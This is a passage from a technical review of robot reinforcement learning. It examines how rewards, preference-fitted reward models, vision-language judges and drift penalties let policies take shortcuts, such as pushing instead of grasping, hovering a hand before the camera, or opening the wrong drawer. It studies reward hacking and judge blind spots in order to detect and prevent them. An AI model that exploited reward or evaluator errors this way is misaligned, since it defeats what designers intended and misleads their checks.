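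Whether a reward can require a hold depends largely on how the code defines one. Yu and colleagues describe one term in the reward for Meta-World's push task as marking a successful grasp, but it requires only that the hand be within 2 cm of the puck and the gripper's reading be above zero. It doesn't test for contact or lifting. When the puck is still at its starting point 20 cm from the goal, meeting those two conditions raises the reward from at most 1 per step to between 1.8 and 3.8, even if the fingers never squeeze anything. This does little harm in a pushing task. If designers copied the same test into the dial's reward machine, though, its memory would record a continuous hold even if a half-open hand had only shoved the dial along from close by.

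The angle check is the only change with no real drawback, because the instruction already asks for 180 degrees. Whether to add stricter conditions depends on how much the designers care about the robot holding the dial. If they want the hold only because the demonstrators happened to grip the dial, the extra conditions lengthen training and rule out workable methods for no benefit. If the benchmark is meant to measure grasping, the pull-out dial is probably the best choice, and a reward machine with contact tests on both fingers is the best option that leaves the scene unchanged.

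### What the training comparisons measured

Recent experiments provide little evidence of how well these remedies change a robot's method. McLean and colleagues' comparison of Meta-World's two reward sets comes closest, since only the older set prescribed a full sequence of movements. The multi-task algorithms did better with the newer set, but McLean and colleagues attribute this largely to its more even scale, which makes future reward easier for the algorithms to estimate. They report success rates but not how the robot moved the objects, so the results don't show whether robots trained on the older rewards gripped more.

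Shen and colleagues concentrated training on moments around contact but kept the objective the same. Their method weights each moment only by the distance between hand and object, so it does not distinguish a shove from a grasp. They too report success rates, so the large gain on pick-place shows that the robot moved the puck to its goal more often, but not whether it carried the puck every time.

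Neither comparison isolates how the reward affects the method the robot learns. To test this, an experiment would train the same algorithm on the dial task with four rewards, using several random seeds for each: the original reward, the joint angle, the joint angle with a hold at the end, and the reward machine. It would measure the share of successful episodes in which both fingers stayed in contact with the dial while it turned, and the number of training steps each policy needed. The experiment would take little computing time, since McLean and colleagues trained a policy on ten Meta-World tasks at once in about six hours on a single graphics processor.

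## Learned rewards and demonstrations as a guard against shortcuts

A contact test or a reward machine works only if the designers can write down the behaviour they want. Instead of doing this for every task, they can base the standard on people's judgements, a model that processes video, or recorded demonstrations. All three contain some information about how the robot moved, which a distance check lacks, but that information doesn't always reach the policy.

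### Rewards fitted to human comparisons

Preference-based training replaces the hand-written reward with one that an algorithm fits to people's choices:

1. The robot acts, and the system cuts its episodes into short clips.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. The algorithm adjusts a reward function so that preferred clips get higher totals.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on this reward, and clips of its new behaviour go back to the person.

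The third step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, use in a general form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

R_A and R_B are the total fitted rewards of the two clips. Suppose the robot grasps a can and carries it to its goal in clip A, and pushes it there in clip B. If people judge only the result, they will choose each clip about half the time, and the formula fits when R_A = R_B, so the two methods tie, as they do under a distance check. If people choose the grasp 73% of the time, its fitted reward is 1 point higher. A fitted reward can therefore depend on the method, but only if the people comparing the clips care about the method and can see it.

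The length of the clips affects what they show. Cho and colleagues cut clips of 64 steps from Meta-World episodes of 250 steps. If a robot pushes a puck to its goal in the first 40 steps, 147 of the 187 possible clips start after the puck has arrived, so nearly four-fifths of them would show the puck at rest but not how it got there.

### The hand in front of the camera

In the best-known failure of this method, from a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and a ball instead of grasping the ball. People preferred those clips, so the fitted reward for hovering went up.

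A camera image has the same weakness as the distance check, because many different scenes produce nearly the same picture. If the ball is 1 metre from the camera and the hand is 20 cm nearer, the hand covers the ball and looks 25% larger than it would at the ball's distance, which is easy to miss on a plain background. Giving the reward function the exact positions of the hand and ball wouldn't have helped, since it would have learned from the same mistaken choices.

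The researchers added depth cues as a remedy. Krakovna and colleagues note that more feedback can also correct a policy that exploits errors in a learned reward, but only if the people giving the feedback notice the error.

In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) render the robot's recent behaviour from four sides during training, and a video model scores how well each clip matches a written description of the task. The system then fits a reward to comparisons between clips, much as it would with human choices. They tested it on ten Meta-World tasks, including pushing and hammering. The extra views reduce the chance that the arm hides something important, but the comparisons come from a model, which may score a push as highly as a grasp.

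Even with a good view, people can misjudge a simulated episode. *SafeStage* (2026) compared automatic safety checks with human judgements of 240 simulated episodes. The two mostly agreed, but the paper doesn't treat the human labels as error-free, because brief contacts and small gaps can be hard to see in rendered video. It can be similarly hard to see whether a finger touches a dial or stops just short of it.

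### A high return and a low success rate in door opening

Many experiments on learning from preferences involve no people. Cho and colleagues trained a policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, until it succeeded every time. They then used its estimates of future reward to label which of two clips was better. This method is inexpensive and repeatable, but the labels reflect Meta-World's hand-written reward, so they won't favor a grasp over a push unless that reward does.

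On the door-opening task, Cho and colleagues' method had the highest return of the methods they compared but a relatively low success rate. It succeeded in 26% to 49% of episodes, depending on the training data, and trailed a rival method, P-IQL, by 6 to 10 percentage points on all four datasets. On three other tasks (picking from a bin, pressing a button and opening a drawer), it had the highest success rate on every dataset. The researchers conclude that the door task's reward is imprecise enough for a policy to exploit.

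They don't describe what the robot did, but a hypothetical example shows how a policy can earn a higher return and still fail. Suppose one policy has the door most of the way open by step 50, then earns 8 points per step for the remaining 200 steps without ever passing the success check. Another opens the door fully at step 120 and earns 10 points per step for the remaining 130. Ignoring the points earned while opening the door, the first policy gets 1,600 points and fails, while the second gets 1,300 and succeeds.

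This is a gap between the reward and the success check, whereas the pushed can shows a gap between the success check and what the designers wanted. In the door task, the success check exposed a policy that was collecting reward without finishing the job. The same kind of check would not expose a policy that pushed a can it was meant to lift, since that policy would do well on both measures. The door result also doesn't show whether the robot opened the door in the intended way. Yu and colleagues, who designed the task, accept both pushing and grasping.

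### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can replace both the person and the hand-written check. The system samples frames from the episode and gives them to the model with the instruction. The model returns either a probability of success or a progress score, which serves as the reward.

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a simple version. The model receives ten evenly spaced frames and the last frame from any extra cameras. It scores the words "true" and "false" instead of writing an explanation, and a formula converts these scores into a probability. In an episode of 150 steps, the ten frames are about 17 steps apart, so a shove lasting ten steps could fall between two of them.

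*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5. In its simulated tests, policies learned faster from progress scores than from a learned yes-or-no reward. But the scale describes only the final state, from 1 for no relevant change to 5 for a state that meets every requirement. A can pushed neatly into place next to a pot should therefore get a 5.

Most available robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures for their training data by pairing a video with a different instruction or by cutting it off early. Neither technique produces a video in which the robot completes the task by another method.

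The main tests of such judges measure different things:

| Test | Result | What the judge had to assess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward, 2,831 episodes on real robots | best of 22 models is off by 0.665 points on average | final state, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| RoboJev, familiar robot | 95.2% balanced accuracy | whether the task was complete at the end |
| RoboJev, unfamiliar labs and robots | 78.2% balanced accuracy | the same |
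| FailBench, 2,197 attempts | best of 13 models has 77% balanced accuracy | whether the attempt succeeded |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50%. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) drew its attempts from 14 public sources. Its best model, Gemini 3 Flash, is no longer among the strongest, but Chen's tests suggest that newer models don't remove the problem. GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on the familiar robot, using only four frames, but its scores separated successes from failures less well in the unfamiliar labs. Some videos don't show whether the attempt succeeded. The person who labelled 200 community recordings for Chen found 65 too ambiguous to judge.

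These judges are still useful for training. Lee and colleagues used theirs to train a real robot arm to put a toy monkey on a towel. Success rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when a person supplied the reward. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% with a person's rewards. Each figure comes from only 20 trials.

The FailBench results also suggest which shortcuts a judge could notice. Models did well when they could infer the outcome from which object moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depend on contact. A can sliding along a table looks different from one moving through the air, so a good model could probably tell a push from a carry if the prompt asked about it. Fingers gripping a dial and a closed fist pressing on its side differ mainly in contact, where the models do little better than guessing. Cropping the video to the relevant area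 raised the best model's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

### Right results with faults on the way

The ideal test would pair episodes that reach the same end state, one by the intended method and one by a shortcut. None of these benchmarks includes such pairs, but two recent projects come close.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, recorded 3,156 successful episodes on a real robot. In 263 of them, the robot made a mistake along the way, such as closing its fingers on nothing or dropping the object. They trained a model whose progress score should fall during the mistake and rise again afterwards, which requires the model to follow what happens during the episode. But the score returns to 1 on completion, so a reward based on the final score would treat a clumsy success and a clean one alike. Rewarding the robot for each change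 in progress wouldn't help much either, because the losses and gains cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. The recorded mistakes are also failed attempts at the intended method rather than different methods that work.

In the other project, *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on scores from a judge, a reward model called Robometer. The simulated robot's task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of episodes in which it failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When they trained on the simulator's measure of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

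They also measured the share of all episodes, including successes, in which the robot opened the upper drawer. With Robometer, this share rose by 15.7 points. Subtracting the failures leaves a 4.8-point rise in episodes where the robot opened both the right drawer and the wrong one, so nearly half of the improvement in success came with an unwanted side effect. The same subtraction gives 3.4 points with the simulator's measure, so that reward did not prevent the side effect either. Both differences are rough because the figures behind them have margins of error of 3 to 5 points.

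Robometer had looked accurate before training because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, a common measure of accuracy. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. These made up only about a sixth of all failures, and in most of the others the robot had made little progress, which is easy to recognise. A learned reward that cannot distinguish pushes from grasps could look equally accurate if most of the failures in its test set were just as easy to recognise.

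Luo and colleagues changed the reward for the drawer task. After each episode, their system puts every object the instruction doesn't name back where it started, re-renders the video and scores the new version, so opening the wrong drawer earns nothing. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures were 24.2% after training on the original reward and 10.8% after training on the new one. This change wouldn't stop the robot from pushing a can, because the can is the object the instruction names.

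Some reward models take the method into account. The prompt for *DenseReward* (2026) lists phases that a task usually goes through, including grasping and lifting, and calls for a lower score when the gripper misses the object. It also calls for a full score when the task is completed, so the two rules conflict if a can arrives without being grasped. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) includes grasp quality among its criteria and gives the wrist cameras priority over the front view in judging whether a grasp is valid. That would probably have caught the hovering hand. But a model that strictly follows such a prompt would also reject a good push in a task that allows pushing.

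*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewards for the same episode can change when someone paraphrases the instruction. Adding "by picking it up" to an instruction may therefore change the score for reasons unrelated to the grasp.

### Penalising drift from the demonstrations

If all the demonstrations show a grasp, designers can use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to them. With π₀ as the reference policy trained by imitation, reinforcement learning maximises

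E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward for the episode and π is the policy in training. The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's episodes, of the logarithm of how much more likely each episode has become. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. Luo and colleagues use the known solution to this problem, in which the best policy gives each episode τ the probability

π(τ) = π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β) / Z

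where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The penalty therefore doesn't forbid anything the reference policy sometimes does. It makes rare behaviour need a larger advantage in reward before it becomes common.

Suppose the reference policy succeeds by grasping in 28% of episodes and by pushing in 1%, and fails in the rest. A successful push earns 1 point because it is fast, a successful grasp earns 0.8, and a failure earns nothing. The formula then gives these results:

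| β | Success rate | Share of successes that are pushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 9% |
| 0.1 | over 99% | 21% |
| 0.05 | over 99% | 66% |

In this example, a β of about 0.2 gives most of the available improvement and keeps most of the grasps. With a much stronger penalty, the robot still fails half the time, and with a much weaker one, pushing replaces grasping. Real training only approximates these figures, because a neural network can't adjust the probability of each episode separately.

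By the same arithmetic, the penalty also holds back better methods. Even if the user wanted the push, a β of 0.2 would keep it to 9% of successes. A method that the reference policy uses once in 10,000 episodes needs a reward advantage of about 9.2β to become as common as one it uses nearly every time. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training SimpleVLA-RL without the penalty.

The penalty also measures changes in the robot's actions, which don't always match what a person would call a change of method. If the robot chooses between pushing and grasping at a single step, raising the probability of the push from 1% to nearly 100% adds a penalty of β ln 100, or about 4.6β. Learning a more careful grasp might require small changes at each of 70 steps. If each change adds 0.1β, the total is 7β, so the penalty would be larger for improving the grasp than for switching to a push.

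Luo and colleagues' results also support this. Policies trained on Robometer ended up about as far from their starting policy as those trained on rewards that didn't encourage opening the wrong drawer, so distance alone couldn't identify the bad change. Wrong-drawer failures also increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so training more gently would only have delayed them.

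Cho and colleagues' method applies a more selective penalty, drawing the policy towards the behaviour in preferred clips and away from the behaviour in rejected ones. If people labelled the clips and preferred grasps, this could discourage pushing without discouraging better grasps. The experiments don't test this, because their labels came from the hand-written reward. A direct test would be to repeat the can task with several values of β and count the grasps.

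### What each approach can detect

The table compares the three approaches on five kinds of episode. The entries are inferences from how the methods work, except for the hovering hand under human comparison and the wrong drawer under a vision-language judge.

| Episode | Human comparisons | Vision-language judge | Penalty for drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot slides a can it was meant to carry | detect it if people care about the method | could detect it, but a score for the final state ignores it | discourages it if the demonstrations show carrying |
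| Closed fist turns a dial the fingers were meant to hold | detect it only with a close view | probably misses it | discourages it, perhaps weakly |
| Hand hovers between camera and object | miss it from one camera | may miss it from one camera | discourages it if the demonstrations show real grasps |
| Robot opens the wrong drawer instead of the right one | detect it if people check which drawer moved | often misses it | slows its spread |
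| Robot finds a better grasp than the demonstrators used | can reward it | can reward it if the result is right | discourages it |

Of the three, only the penalty can preserve a grasp even if nobody recognises that the robot could push the object instead, but it doesn't distinguish shortcuts from improvements. People can if they have a good view and know what to look for. Vision-language models are the cheapest way to judge thousands of real episodes, but most current models assess the result rather than how the robot achieved it.

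In a simulator, designers can check before training whether a learned reward will encourage pushing, by adapting a test that Luo and colleagues used for wrong-drawer failures. The designers would run the starting policy a few hundred times, use the simulator's contact readings to separate pushes from grasps, and compare the average reward of successful pushes with the average over all attempts. If the pushes score higher, even gentle training will tend to make them more common. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the test took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for a single training run, and correctly predicted whether the behavior would become more or less common in all nine cases.
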